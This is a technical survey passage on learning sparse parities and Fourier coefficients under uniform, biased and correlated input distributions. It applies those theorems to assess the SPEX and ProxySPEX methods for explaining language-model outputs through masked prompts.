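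Barzilai and Shamir prove, without using statistical queries, that two-layer networks trained in the ordinary way on one example at a time cannot learn certain periodic functions, the continuous counterparts of parities, from polynomially many examples. If the average gradient is much smaller than the sampling noise, the weights move almost like a random walk. In 1,000 dimensions, a random direction has an alignment of only about 0.03 with any particular direction, so the network takes a very long time to find the relevant one.

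The difficulty lies in training, since a network whose width is proportional to k can compute a parity of k inputs, as *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) points out. The paper proves that a class of gradient methods needs a far larger effective width at the start of training, because the gradients are zero for every target when that width is below a threshold.

### Experiments on sparse parities

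In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four out of 10, 20 or 30 inputs. Every main configuration had at least one learning rate at which 5 or more of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. The error usually stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly. None of a million runs finished unusually early, so the networks were not finding the answer by luck.

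The gradient contains a faint signal from the start of training. Suppose a single neuron adds up 21 inputs with equal weights and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the target is x₁x₂, and training rewards correlation with the label. The derivative with respect to each input's weight is then, up to sign, a Fourier coefficient of the function that is 1 when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, which is a rescaled majority. For x₁ and x₂, the coefficient is on a single input and has size 0.088. For any other input, it is on a set of three inputs and has size 0.0046. About 7,700 examples are enough to distinguish the two sizes.

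In general, the signal shrinks like n^(−(k−1)/2), so the learner needs about n^(k−1) examples. For a parity of four inputs among 1,001, the larger derivative is only 0.000013, and distinguishing it from the smaller one takes about 500 billion examples. Majority spreads its weight evenly over all sets of the same size, so it correlates slightly with every candidate parity, about as strongly as Parseval's identity allows.

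*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer network can learn k-sparse parities from about n^(k−1) examples when training keeps only the sign of each gradient. This matches the lower bound of order n^k queries because each example contributes to the gradients of n input weights. For ordinary fully connected networks, *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes n^(k−1) steps as a conjectured minimum, proved only under extra assumptions such as added noise.

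Later experiments have stayed at a similar scale. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) used parities of two inputs among 400, three among 100 and four among 50. Each has between about 80,000 and 230,000 candidate sets. Barak and colleagues found that the exponent in the number of steps increases as n grows, so extrapolating from small experiments may underestimate the difficulty of large problems.

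Training succeeds much faster when consecutive examples are related. In *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2026) generated strings by a random walk that flips at most one input per step. A parity changes exactly when the flipped input is in S, so a learner that tracks changes in the label finds a set of five among 50 inputs after about 114 flips on average. They proved that a two-layer network can use this information if its training compares changes in its output with changes in the label. For fixed k, the network then needs a number of examples roughly proportional to n.

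In their experiments, a four-layer network learned a parity of five inputs among 50 from random-walk data but made no significant progress on independent strings. Training on one example at a time with squared error also worked, and sometimes did better. With large batches and standard losses the advantage disappears, because an average over a long walk is close to an average over independent strings. Networks typically learn low-order terms first on independent data, but on the random walk they learned the terms of a seven-input function at about the same time.

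### Isolated parities in trained networks

The statistical-query bound matters to explainers because it suggests which functions trained networks compute. If training cannot find a large parity without help from smaller sets, trained networks should contain few such parities. The bound does not limit the explainer itself, which has membership queries.

The expectation applies to isolated parities, not to all high-order terms. Abbe and colleagues measure isolation by the leap, the largest number of new inputs that any term introduces when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The selector's terms can go in the order x₂, x₁x₂, x₃, x₁x₃, and each adds at most one new input, so its leap is 1. A function with the terms x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on also has leap 1, whatever its degree. A parity of five inputs has leap 5. On independent uniform inputs, the leap largely determines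 how long gradient descent takes.

The experiments support this expectation for parities of five or more inputs, but not for isolated pairs and triples, which networks routinely learn among 100 to 400 inputs.

Real training data also differ from uniform random strings because words in natural text depend on each other and a parity can correlate with simpler features. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) proved that a network can learn large parities if training starts with strings in which few inputs are active. Text can also include intermediate results. If a document gives the running product after each factor, the product of twenty signs becomes nineteen products of two, each of which is easy to learn.

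The masked-model function creates a further gap, because its inputs are choices to keep or mask parts of one prompt, and no one trained the network on those. Suppose a prompt lists the number −1 twenty times and asks for the product of the visible entries. As long as the instruction stays visible, a language model that follows it answers 1 when an even number of entries are visible and −1 when an odd number are. This answer is the parity of the twenty keep-or-mask choices, although the model never had to learn that parity from examples. Such prompts are probably rare, but on this one, an explainer that estimates coefficients only on sets of up to five entries would miss the function's only nonzero coefficient, which is on the set of all twenty.

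## What changes when inputs are not drawn uniformly

Almost every guarantee so far bounds the error over uniformly random strings. For masks, this means keeping each part of the prompt with probability 1/2. With 1,000 parts, more than 99% of these masks keep between 450 and 550 parts. If the learner keeps each part with probability 0.9, more than 99% of masks keep between 870 and 930. The two sets of masks hardly overlap, so a function that predicts the network well on one may predict it badly on the other.

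### A basis for biased inputs

Suppose the inputs are still independent, but xᵢ has mean μᵢ, so it equals +1 with probability (1 + μᵢ)/2. The usual coefficient formula then fails. Furst, Jackson and Smith (1991), in *Improved Learning of AC0 Functions*, solved this with a basis that Bahadur had published in 1961. It standardises each input by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation:

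zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)/√(1 − μᵢ²).

The basis function φ_S is the product of the zᵢ in S. Each zᵢ has mean 0 and mean square 1, so φ_S·φ_T averages to 0 if S and T differ and to 1 if they are equal. Every function f is therefore a weighted sum of the φ_S, with weights

f̂_μ(S) = E_μ[f(x) φ_S(x)],

where E_μ is the average over the biased strings. Parseval's identity holds with the same average. If every mean is zero, φ_S is the parity χ_S.

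Substituting xᵢ = μᵢ + √(1 − μᵢ²)·zᵢ into the ordinary Fourier expansion gives the new coefficients in terms of the old ones:

f̂_μ(S) = Π_{i∈S} √(1 − μᵢ²) · Σ_{T⊇S} f̂(T) Π_{i∈T∖S} μᵢ.

A term on the set T becomes a combination of terms on subsets of T, so the degree of f is the same under every such distribution, but the sparsity of f can change greatly.

### A parity of ten inputs

At a keep probability of 0.9, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so zᵢ is 1/3 for a kept part and −3 for a masked one. The parity of a set T of ten inputs becomes

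χ_T = Π_{i∈T} (0.8 + 0.6 zᵢ),

and its coefficient on a subset S of T is 0.8^(10−|S|) · 0.6^|S|. Each single input has a coefficient of 0.8⁹ · 0.6, or about 0.08. Under uniform inputs these coefficients are all zero.

On average, one of the ten inputs is masked, so the product of any given nine is +1 in 57% of the masks. In those masks, the parity of all ten equals the remaining input.

If the ten inputs are hidden among 1,000, a learner can find them by estimating 1,000 single-input coefficients. About 12,000 random examples are enough to distinguish a coefficient of 0.08 from 0 for all the inputs at once, with roughly 99% confidence. The statistical-query lower bound for parities under the uniform distribution does not apply, because it requires parities to be uncorrelated. When each input takes one of its two values with probability 0.9, two parities have correlation 0.8^r, where r is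 the number of inputs in exactly one of them.

For a parity of k inputs, the single-input coefficients are largest when μ² = 1 − 1/k. For k = 10, that means keeping 97.4% of the parts, which raises the coefficients to 0.197 and lowers the number of examples needed to about 2,000. At a fixed keep probability of 0.9, the coefficients fall exponentially with k, to 0.009 for 20 inputs and 0.00001 for 50. The prompt that asks for the product of twenty −1s has k = 20, and keeping 98.7% of its entries gives each one a coefficient of 0.14.

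### An output that needs twenty parts

Suppose a model solves a puzzle only if it can see all twenty clues. Let f be 1 if the solution appears and 0 otherwise. Then f is the product of twenty factors (1 + xᵢ)/2, and under uniform masks every nonzero coefficient has size 2^(−20). The solution appears for about one mask in a million, so a learner that draws 100,000 masks has only a 9% chance of drawing one that produces it. The zero function has an error of about one in a million, so it satisfies the uniform guarantees for any practical ε, but it is wrong on the original prompt, which contains all the clues.

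At a keep probability of 0.9, the solution appears in 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the masks. Each factor becomes 0.9 + 0.3zᵢ, so the coefficient on a set of j clues is 0.12 · 3^(−j), which is 0.04 for a single clue and 0.014 for a pair. Sets of at most three clues hold 87% of the weight. If the prompt has 1,000 parts, about 6,000 masks are enough to identify the twenty clues from their single-input coefficients.

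A learner that knows the rule is an AND can do better by crossing off every part that is missing from a mask on which the solution appears. About 110 such masks eliminate all 980 irrelevant parts with 99% probability, and the learner needs about 900 masks in total to get them. If masks were drawn uniformly, 17 such masks would be enough, but the learner would need about 18 million in total to get them.

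Masks with a high keep probability do worse than uniform masks when the output changes only if many parts are masked together. If a prompt states a fact six times and the model fails only when all six copies are masked, uniform masks produce the failure 1.6% of the time. Masks that keep 90% of the parts produce it about once in a million draws, and the largest coefficient of the failure is about 0.0007.

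### Searching for heavy biased coefficients

The functions φ_S can take very large values. At 0.9, φ_S reaches 59,049 in absolute value when S has ten members and all of them are masked, so averaging f·φ_S over a modest number of random masks can be unreliable. Kalai and colleagues avoid this with membership queries. They sample the inputs in S uniformly and the others with their usual bias, and they prove that

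f̂_μ(S) = Π_{i∈S} √(1 − μᵢ²) · E[f(x) χ_S(x)],

where the average is over this mixed distribution. The values of χ_S are ±1, so the necessary number of queries does not depend on the bias. The same change works for the group weights in the Goldreich–Levin search, which therefore finds all the heavy coefficients under any product distribution (one with independent inputs) in time polynomial in n and 1/θ.

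The formula also limits how large the coefficients can be. If f has values between −1 and 1 and each input is kept with probability 0.9, a coefficient on k inputs is at most 0.6^k in absolute value, which is 0.22 for three inputs and 0.006 for ten.

### Circuits with few layers under bias

Furst and colleagues extended the theorem of Linial, Mansour and Nisan to independent inputs with unknown means. Their learner estimates each mean, standardises the inputs and estimates all the coefficients up to some degree. If β is 1 divided by the probability of the least likely value of any input, the degree that their proof requires for a circuit of depth D and size s is

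(5β log₂(4s/ε))^(D+2).

For fixed β, the learner still runs in quasi-polynomial time. But the degree bound for a DNF is already impractical for uniform inputs, where β is 2. At a keep probability of 0.9, β is 10 and the bound is 625 times as large.

Their second method, which Umesh Vazirani found independently, converts biased inputs into fair bits. A small circuit can produce a biased bit from fair ones. For example, the rule "b₁, or b₂ if b₁ is false, or both b₃ and b₄ if b₁ and b₂ are false" is true with probability 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. The learner reverses this by replacing each observed input bit with randomly chosen bits that would have produced it. These bits are uniformly random, and f is a circuit in them with two extra layers, so the original low-degree algorithm applies. The complexity grows much more slowly with β than in the first method, but the extra layers raise the degree.

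### Averages in place of membership queries

The Goldreich–Levin search needs pairs of strings that agree on most inputs. Bshouty and Feldman (2002), in *On Using Extended Statistical Queries to Avoid Membership Queries*, replaced these pairs with averages. In an extended statistical query, the learner chooses both a property and a distribution, and receives the property's average under that distribution, to within the tolerance. Bshouty and Feldman allow only product distributions in which each input is +1 with probability ρ, 1/2 or 1 − ρ, for a constant ρ.

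A short calculation shows why these three probabilities are enough. Take the group of sets whose members among the first j inputs are exactly those in T. Leave the first j inputs fair, and give each later input a mean of +r or −r by a coin toss, where r = 1 − 2ρ. The average of f(x)χ_T(x) is then

Σ f̂(S) Π_{i∈S∖T} μᵢ, summed over the sets S in the group.

If the learner squares this number and averages the squares over many rounds of coin tosses, the cross terms cancel and leave

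Σ f̂(S)² r^(2|S∖T|).

This is the group's weight, discounted for each later input in S. For the selector with T = {1} and ρ = 0.1, it is 0.32, while the true weight is 0.5. With the same ρ, a set with three later inputs counts for 26% of its weight, and a set with ten counts for 1.2%.

Because of the discount, the search finds heavy coefficients only on sets of up to about log n inputs, which is enough to learn decision trees and DNFs. In exchange, the learner can tolerate errors that repeating a query cannot correct. Under persistent noise, for example, querying the same string again returns the same wrong answer, but averaging over many different strings still works. The learner can also handle a source that randomly changes some of the inputs in each string before evaluating f, though here Bshouty and Feldman claim only weak learning for DNFs.

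### Randomly perturbed distributions

When every input is kept with the same probability, the coefficient of an input that affects the function can still be zero, even if that probability is far from 1/2. In the selector, the biased coefficient of x₁ is √(1 − μ₁²) · (μ₂ − μ₃)/2, which is zero whenever x₂ and x₃ have the same mean and nonzero when their means differ.

Kalai and colleagues turned this into a general model. An adversary chooses f and an approximate mean for each input, and then a random shift between −c and c changes each mean. They proved that, with high probability, every subset of a small heavy set also has a noticeable coefficient. A learner with only random examples can therefore build the heavy sets one input at a time:

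1. Start with the empty set.
2. For each set found so far, estimate the coefficient on that set plus one more input.
3. Keep the larger set if the estimate is above a cutoff, and repeat up to size d.

This learner skips most of the roughly n^d sets that the low-degree algorithm would check. In this model, Kalai and colleagues learn DNFs and agnostically learn decision trees in polynomial time from random examples alone. No known algorithm does either under the uniform distribution.

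Boosting doesn't work here because, after the first round, the reweighted problem depends on the random means, so the shifts no longer make bad cases unlikely. The learner has to reconstruct the DNF from one list of heavy coefficients. *Learning DNF Expressions from Fourier Spectrum* (Feldman, 2012) gives a simple way to do this. The learner starts with g = 0. Whenever a coefficient of g differs from the listed one by more than γ, the learner corrects it and then clips g to [−1, 1]. Each correction lowers the squared error by at least γ², so there are at most 1/γ² of them. For a ten-term DNF with uniform inputs, exact coefficients and an expected error rate of 10%, γ is about 0.0095 and the limit is about 11,000 corrections.

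The perturbation theorem has weak constants. With c = 0.2 and sets of at most three inputs, if a set has coefficient 0.1, the theorem guarantees only that its subsets have coefficients above 2.5 × 10^(−20), with 95% probability. The selector does far better. If the input means lie randomly within 0.2 of zero, the coefficient of x₁ exceeds 0.01 about 90% of the time. For a parity of five inputs, the same shifts typically give single-input coefficients of about 0.00004, so finding them among 1,000 inputs takes tens of billions of examples. At a fixed keep probability of 0.9, these coefficients are 0.25 and about 1,300 examples are enough. A learner that controls the distribution should therefore use a large bias, even though a small random shift makes the problem easy in theory.

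### Inputs that depend on each other

When inputs are correlated, an irrelevant input can look relevant. Suppose f = x₂, both x₂ and x₇ are fair coins, and x₇ equals x₂ 90% of the time. Then x₇ has a correlation of 0.8 with the output, although f does not depend on x₇.

*Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields*, by Chandrasekaran and Klivans, handles this by comparing only examples that agree on an input's neighbours. A Markov random field is a distribution with a graph on the inputs, in which each input is independent of all the others given the values of its neighbours. For each input and each setting of its neighbours, the learner estimates the covariance between the input and the output, and it keeps the input if any of these covariances is large. In the example, x₇ has the single neighbour x₂. With x₂ fixed, the output is constant, so its covariance with x₇ is zero. With x₇ fixed,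 the covariance between x₂ and the output is 0.36.

Irrelevant inputs always get zero. For relevant inputs, Chandrasekaran and Klivans need only the terms that set each input's individual bias to be randomly perturbed. The interactions can stay as the adversary chose them. If f depends on k inputs, each input has at most d neighbours in the interaction graph, and the interactions are bounded, the learner finds f exactly. The number of examples grows exponentially with d + k, so the running time is polynomial when d and k are both at most of order log n. The learner must know the graph or first recover it from unlabelled examples.

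Furst and colleagues asked in 1991 which dependent distributions allow a similar result for circuits with few layers. *Learning AC0 Under Graphical Models* (Chandrasekaran, Gaitonde and colleagues, 2026) gave a quasi-polynomial learner for a large family of them. As Feng and colleagues describe the proof, it uses the same idea as the proof for fair coins. A sampler turns random bits into a correlated string. As a function of those bits, f is a circuit with few layers, so a low-degree polynomial approximates it. An inverse sampler then recovers suitable random bits from an observed string. If each recovered bit depends on only a few inputs, the polynomial still has low degree in the original inputs.

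The proof assumes that correlations in the distribution fade with distance in the graph, and that the number of vertices within distance ℓ of any vertex grows only polynomially in ℓ. In a square grid, 221 vertices lie within distance 10 of a given vertex. In a tree where every vertex has three neighbours, the number is 3,070, and it roughly doubles with each further step.

Feng and colleagues removed the second assumption. Their sampler goes through the inputs repeatedly, redrawing each one given its neighbours, and their inverse sampler runs these updates backwards. Finding the final value of one input usually requires only about log n of the random choices, however fast the graph grows. However, the method needs weaker correlations. In the Ising model, where each edge favours agreement or disagreement between two inputs, it allows edges that would make an isolated pair agree between 47%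 and 53% of the time when each input has four neighbours. Requiring only that correlations fade with distance would allow 33% to 67%.

Both results assume that the learner knows the distribution and has only random examples. With membership queries, *Learning DNF through Generalized Fourier Representations* (2025) extends the Kushilevitz–Mansour search beyond product distributions and uses it to learn decision trees and DNFs. The difficulty is that a single AND of inputs has spectral norm 1 under uniform inputs but can have a large norm under other distributions. The norm grows even when the inputs are independent but biased. At a keep probability of 0.9, the twenty-clue AND has norm 1.2²⁰, or about 38.

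### Choosing the keep probability

An explainer draws its own masks, so it can keep them independent and choose the means. The table compares two choices.

| Pattern | Quantity | Keep 0.5 | Keep 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 10 parts | coefficient of each single part | 0 | 0.08 |
| Parity of 10 parts | coefficient on all ten | 1 | 0.006 |
| Output that needs 20 parts | share of masks with the output | 0.0001% | 12% |
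| Failure only if 6 copies are all masked | share of masks with the failure | 1.6% | 0.0001% |
| Selector | coefficient of x₁ alone | 0 | 0 |

A high keep probability makes large patterns visible in the coefficients of small sets and keeps the queried prompts close to the original, but it makes the coefficients harder to interpret. At 0.5, the parity has one nonzero coefficient, which identifies the ten parts that act together. At 0.9 it has 1,024, and a coefficient of 0.08 on one part could equally come from a weak effect of that part alone. The learner can resolve the ambiguity by using the biased masks only to find candidate parts, then querying uniform settings of those parts with everything else kept.

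If the learner recovers f exactly, the distribution affects how many masks it needs but not the answer, because an exact formula is right on every input. If it approximates f, the error bound holds only for the distribution that produced the masks. A learner that does not know which patterns to expect can draw half its masks at 0.5 and half at 0.9, and it then needs at most twice as many as it would at the better of the two.

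Kalai and colleagues also studied a mixture in which each mask has its own keep probability, drawn at random from an interval around 1/2. They proved that polynomially many random examples from this mixture are enough to learn any decision tree of depth O(log n) exactly. With 1,000 parts, the learner can estimate a mask's keep probability to within about two percentage points from the share of parts kept. It can therefore group the masks afterwards and compare how each part behaves at different levels of masking.

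## Two explainers of language models, SPEX and ProxySPEX, set against the theorems

SPEX and ProxySPEX both mask each part of a prompt with probability 1/2, so the relevant theorems are those for uniform strings. Each method produces a short list of Fourier coefficients that predicts the masked-model function f on one prompt. SPEX chooses its masks according to a design, as a learner with membership queries can, while ProxySPEX draws them at random.

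### How SPEX decodes a spectrum

SPEX is a version of the random-bucket search, which sorts the sets into buckets and then flips the n inputs one at a time to identify the set behind each large bucket. SPEX flips groups of inputs instead. Flipping every input in a group G changes the sign of the coefficient on S exactly when G and S share an odd number of inputs, so each group flip gives one bit about S. Kang and colleagues take the groups from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. Any two sets of at most five inputs then give different strings of bits, and a standard decoding algorithm recovers the set from its bits.

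For an input with 1,000 parts, SPEX uses 55 group flips instead of 1,000 single flips. With the default settings, it uses 256 buckets and repeats the procedure with three independent groupings, which takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 model runs. An input with 100 parts takes 31,488 runs.

Small coefficients in the same bucket can reverse some of the bits. Kang and colleagues prove that the basic decoder still finds S if the number of inputs in S plus the number of wrong bits is at most five. The decoder therefore tolerates three wrong bits out of 55 when S is a pair, and none when S has five inputs. A second decoder, which retries with the least certain bits reversed, tolerates somewhat more. After decoding a set, SPEX subtracts its term from all three groupings. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its bucket, so SPEX repeats the decoding until it finds no new sets.

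The proof covers one bucket at a time. Kang and colleagues leave theoretical analysis of the whole algorithm to future work. They derived SPEX from a sparse Fourier transform published in 2014 and report that the original transform fails on every problem in their paper. Real spectra are probably messier than the signals that transform was designed for.

### How ProxySPEX reads a spectrum off trees

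ProxySPEX first runs the network on α·n·log₂ n uniformly random masks, with α between 2 and 8. At α = 8, this is about 19,700 masks for 300 parts and 3,700 for 75. It then fits boosted trees to the scores, building a sum of many small trees, each fitted to the error that the earlier ones leave.

The trees' Fourier coefficients can be computed exactly from their structure. If a node tests input i, its coefficients on S and on S ∪ {i} are half the sum and half the difference of its two subtrees' coefficients on S. Bellare's bound on the spectral norm uses the same decomposition. ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients, and about 200 are enough to predict as well as the full list. It can then re-estimate the coefficients it kept by regression on the same masks.

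### The experiments

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets. DistilBERT, a small classifier, scored the sentiment of 160 film reviews. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 100 questions each from HotpotQA, which requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP, which requires counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage. The parts were words for the film reviews and DROP, and sentences for HotpotQA.

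They measured faithfulness by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the prediction's mean squared error to the variance of f. They estimated it on 10,000 fresh random masks per prompt. The table compares SPEX with the better of two linear methods, which give each part its own weight and ignore interactions.

| Dataset | Parts | Model runs per prompt | Terms SPEX kept | R², SPEX | R², linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
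| Sentiment | 32–63 | 22,000–28,000 | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment | 256–511 | 35,000–39,000 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 | about 43,000 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 22,000–28,000 | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 39,000–43,000 | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 16,000–22,000 | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 28,000–31,000 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

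On the shortest HotpotQA prompts, those with 14 parts or fewer, SPEX's budget exceeds the number of possible masks, so it could almost tabulate f. It still misses 13% of the variance there, which suggests that its decoder cannot find some of the weight.

*ProxySPEX* reports results for reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA prompts of 64 to 128 sentences, and image captions scored by CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Given the same masks, ProxySPEX is on average 15% to 25% more faithful than a sparse linear model, and the gap widens as masks are added. On reviews and captions it matches SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. Including the time to fit the trees, it is about three times as fast on DistilBERT and five times as fast on CLIP. For the question-answering tasks, the main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters but the appendix lists one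 with 3 billion, so it is unclear which produced those results. Both sizes are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

### What a faithfulness score guarantees

By Parseval's identity, 1 − R² is the sum of the squared errors in all 2ⁿ coefficients, divided by the variance of f. So, with no assumption about f, any coefficient the list omits is at most √(1 − R²) standard deviations of the score in absolute value. This bound is 0.26 standard deviations at R² = 0.93 and 0.65 at R² = 0.58. To be sure that the list omits nothing above 0.1 standard deviations, a reader needs an R² of at least 0.99, which no row of the table reaches.

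In the Goldreich–Levin search, the user sets a threshold, and the theorem gives a number of queries that is enough to find every coefficient above it. Users of SPEX and ProxySPEX instead set the number of queries and learn afterwards how much the returned list of coefficients could have missed.

### Chosen queries and exact answers

Membership queries are possible even for a model behind a commercial interface, if the interface returns probabilities. Kang and colleagues explained answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with the difference between the log probabilities of "True" and "False" as the score. Because SPEX uses membership queries, the statistical-query lower bound for parities does not apply to it.

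The answers are also nearly exact. A network with fixed weights returns the same score for the same input apart from rounding, although a hosted model may vary slightly between runs. Most of the noise in SPEX comes from small coefficients that share a bucket with a large one, and repeating a query does not reduce it.

### The range of the output

Most of the theorems assume that f takes values between −1 and 1. A classifier's raw score (its logit) and the logarithm of an answer's probability are both unbounded, so the learner has to rescale f, which lowers the threshold θ by the same factor. If the scores stay within ±8 and the goal is to find every coefficient of size at least 0.5, θ is 0.5/8 = 1/16. The best general search then takes on the order of n/θ² queries, or about 77,000 for 300 parts, ignoring logarithmic factors. SPEX uses 35,328 queries at that length. In practice, nobody knows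 the largest absolute score without evaluating f on every mask, and a single unusual mask can determine it.

Replacing the logit with a probability would keep the output between 0 and 1, but it would also change the interactions. For example, the logit 1 + x₁ + x₂ has no interaction between the two parts, but the corresponding probability has a coefficient of 0.17 on each part and −0.06 on the pair. Whether two parts interact can therefore depend on whether the score is a logit or a probability.

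### Low degree

The best evidence about degree comes from a baseline that Kang and colleagues used, which fits a polynomial with a term for every set of up to d parts by regression on uniform masks. The R² of any polynomial of degree d is at most the share of f's variance on sets of size 1 to d, so each score in the table is a lower bound on that share.

| Dataset | Parts | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 |
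|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment | 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | not run |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | not run |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | not run | not run |

The sentiment classifier has low degree on short reviews, but the language model does not to the same extent. On DROP passages of about 50 words, the regression estimates 1,276 coefficients from more than 20,000 masks, so estimation error explains only a small part of the variance it misses. Roughly 45% of the variance must lie on sets of three or more words. The theorems for functions of degree exactly d therefore do not apply, and the versions for functions of almost low degree apply but leave a large error.

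The method becomes infeasible as prompts grow, so there is no comparable evidence for the long prompts that SPEX was built for. On those prompts, SPEX can only return small sets, so finding small sets in its output is not evidence that f has low degree.

### Sparsity

Short lists of terms predict much of the variance. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, SPEX keeps 82 terms and reaches an R² of 0.71, compared with 0.59 for a linear model with a weight for every word. SPEX does worse on DROP, where 77 terms leave 42% of the variance unexplained at 32 to 63 words. Either many small coefficients account for that variance or SPEX misses some large ones. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when the structure is not sparse.

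Eskenazis and colleagues' theorem on approximately sparse functions comes closest to this setting, because it allows f some weight outside a short list and above a chosen degree. For a 400-word review with 100 important sets of at most three words, and a score whose standard deviation is a quarter of its maximum, the theorem requires 5.7 million masks to bring the error beyond the unavoidable leftover down to 10% of the variance with 95% confidence. SPEX uses 35,328. The theorem's count is enough for the worst case, so SPEX may well succeed with far fewer masks, but no one has proved when it does.

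### Uniform masks

Both explainers meet this assumption by design, because they learn from uniform masks and measure R² on them. But R² then describes how f behaves when about half the prompt is missing, and an output that needs many parts of the prompt at once hardly ever appears under those conditions.

A second experiment tests the explanations closer to the original prompt. Each method uses its coefficients to predict which r parts would change the output most if they were masked together. The researchers then mask only those parts and measure the change. *ProxySPEX* reports larger changes than a linear model produces on all four datasets. For prompts of 32 to 63 parts, Kang and colleagues found that SPEX did about as well on reviews as methods that list every pair, and better on the other two datasets. These results suggest that the important parts found on half-masked prompts also matter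 on nearly complete ones, though the experiment tests only a few masks per prompt.

### Why boosted trees depend on subsets

ProxySPEX could choose which masks to query, as SPEX does, but it uses uniformly random masks and so learns from random examples. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, analysed what trees can learn from such examples. Most tree software is greedy, meaning that at each node it tests the input that correlates best with the output among the examples that reach the node. If f = x₁x₂, neither x₁ nor x₂ correlates with the output until the path has tested the other. The irrelevant inputs don't correlate with it either, so the first tests are in effect random.

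Tan and colleagues prove that, with m examples and n inputs, the path of any given string tests x₁ or x₂ with probability at most 2(log₂ m + 2)/(n − 1). For 20,000 masks and 300 parts this bound is 11%, so a greedy tree leaves at least 89% of the variance unexplained on average. A similar result holds for every function with a leap above 1. If the leap is at most 1 and the coefficients do not happen to cancel, a number of examples proportional to log n is enough.

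Their ensembles average separately grown trees, as a random forest does, whereas ProxySPEX uses boosting. The extension to boosting below is an inference from how boosting works, and neither paper proves it.

When boosting minimises squared error, the choice of each split depends on the scores only through averages over the masks that reach the node. Fitting the trees is therefore close to making a series of statistical queries, with a tolerance that depends on the number of masks at the node. Suppose f is the parity of a set S, and the path to a node has fixed the inputs in J. The average of χ_S(x)·xᵢ at that node is zero unless i is the only member of S outside J, so no split has any real gain until the path has fixed all but one of the inputs in S. Earlier trees don't help, because they leave the whole parity in the error.

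Boosting can still find small isolated sets by chance, because it adds up thousands of trees. The largest setting in *ProxySPEX* is 5,000 trees, which have 80,000 nodes at the fifth level if each path has five tests. If uninformative splits pick inputs at random among 300, about 2,100 of these nodes have a member of a given pair among their four earlier tests, and the fifth test can then detect the pair. For a parity of five inputs, all four earlier tests must be on inputs in S. The chance that this happens at one or more of the 80,000 nodes is about 0.1%.

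The general lower bound for statistical queries would not rule out success here, because at a tolerance of 0.01 it requires only about 2 million queries for five inputs among 300, and 5,000 such trees compare about 47 million candidate splits. The trees fail because nearly all of those splits are uninformative in the same way. The comparison with statistical queries is looser for the trees of unlimited depth that ProxySPEX also tries, because their leaves may contain so few masks that individual scores matter.

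A simulation in *ProxySPEX* is consistent with this argument. Boosted trees did poorly on a function built from ten random sets of five inputs, with no terms on smaller sets. When the function also included terms on all the subsets of those sets, boosted trees did far better than a linear model, a random forest or a small neural network.

SPEX can decode a set of five inputs as easily when none of its subsets has a large coefficient as when all of them do, provided the noise in its bucket is low enough. Both methods would miss the parity of twenty entries from the prompt that asks for a product of −1s, but the failure would show up as an R² near zero.

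### Evidence that interactions come with their subsets

The ProxySPEX researchers ran SPEX on 20 prompts from each of the review and caption tasks, increasing the number of masks until R² exceeded 0.9. They then listed the sets with the largest coefficients. For each set on the list, on average more than 80% of the sets formed by removing one input were also on it. By a second measure, nearly every set on the list could be built up one input at a time with each intermediate set also on the list, which is the property that trees need. The strictest measure, which requires every subset to be on the list, fell somewhat as the list grew.

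The first measure is easy to satisfy because a single input has only one smaller subset, the empty set, whose coefficient is the average score and is usually on the list. If half the listed sets are single inputs and half are pairs, the measure averages 80% when only 60% of the pairs' members are on the list. The evidence also comes only from a sentiment classifier and an image-text model, and it depends on SPEX, which decodes small sets more reliably than large ones. For language models that generate text, the evidence is indirect. Boosted trees beat linear models on HotpotQA and DROP, which would be very unlikely if most interactions were isolated.

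When a set has a large coefficient, there is also a mathematical reason to expect large ones on its subsets. If an answer needs three sentences at once, f is an AND of three inputs, and an AND has coefficients of equal size on all subsets of its inputs. If any one of the three sentences is enough, f is an OR, whose coefficients have the same size as the AND's except on the empty set. For a parity to appear without its subsets, masking any one part must have no effect on average, which requires the effects to cancel exactly.

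### The trees' coefficients and the network's

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, point out that ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the network. Their method, ProxySHAP, also fits boosted trees, but it can then estimate the interactions in the residual, the difference between f and the trees' prediction, and add them to the trees' interactions. The sum is correct on average if the masks used to estimate the residual's interactions are independent of those used to fit the trees. ProxySHAP uses the same masks for both, which worked better in their experiments.

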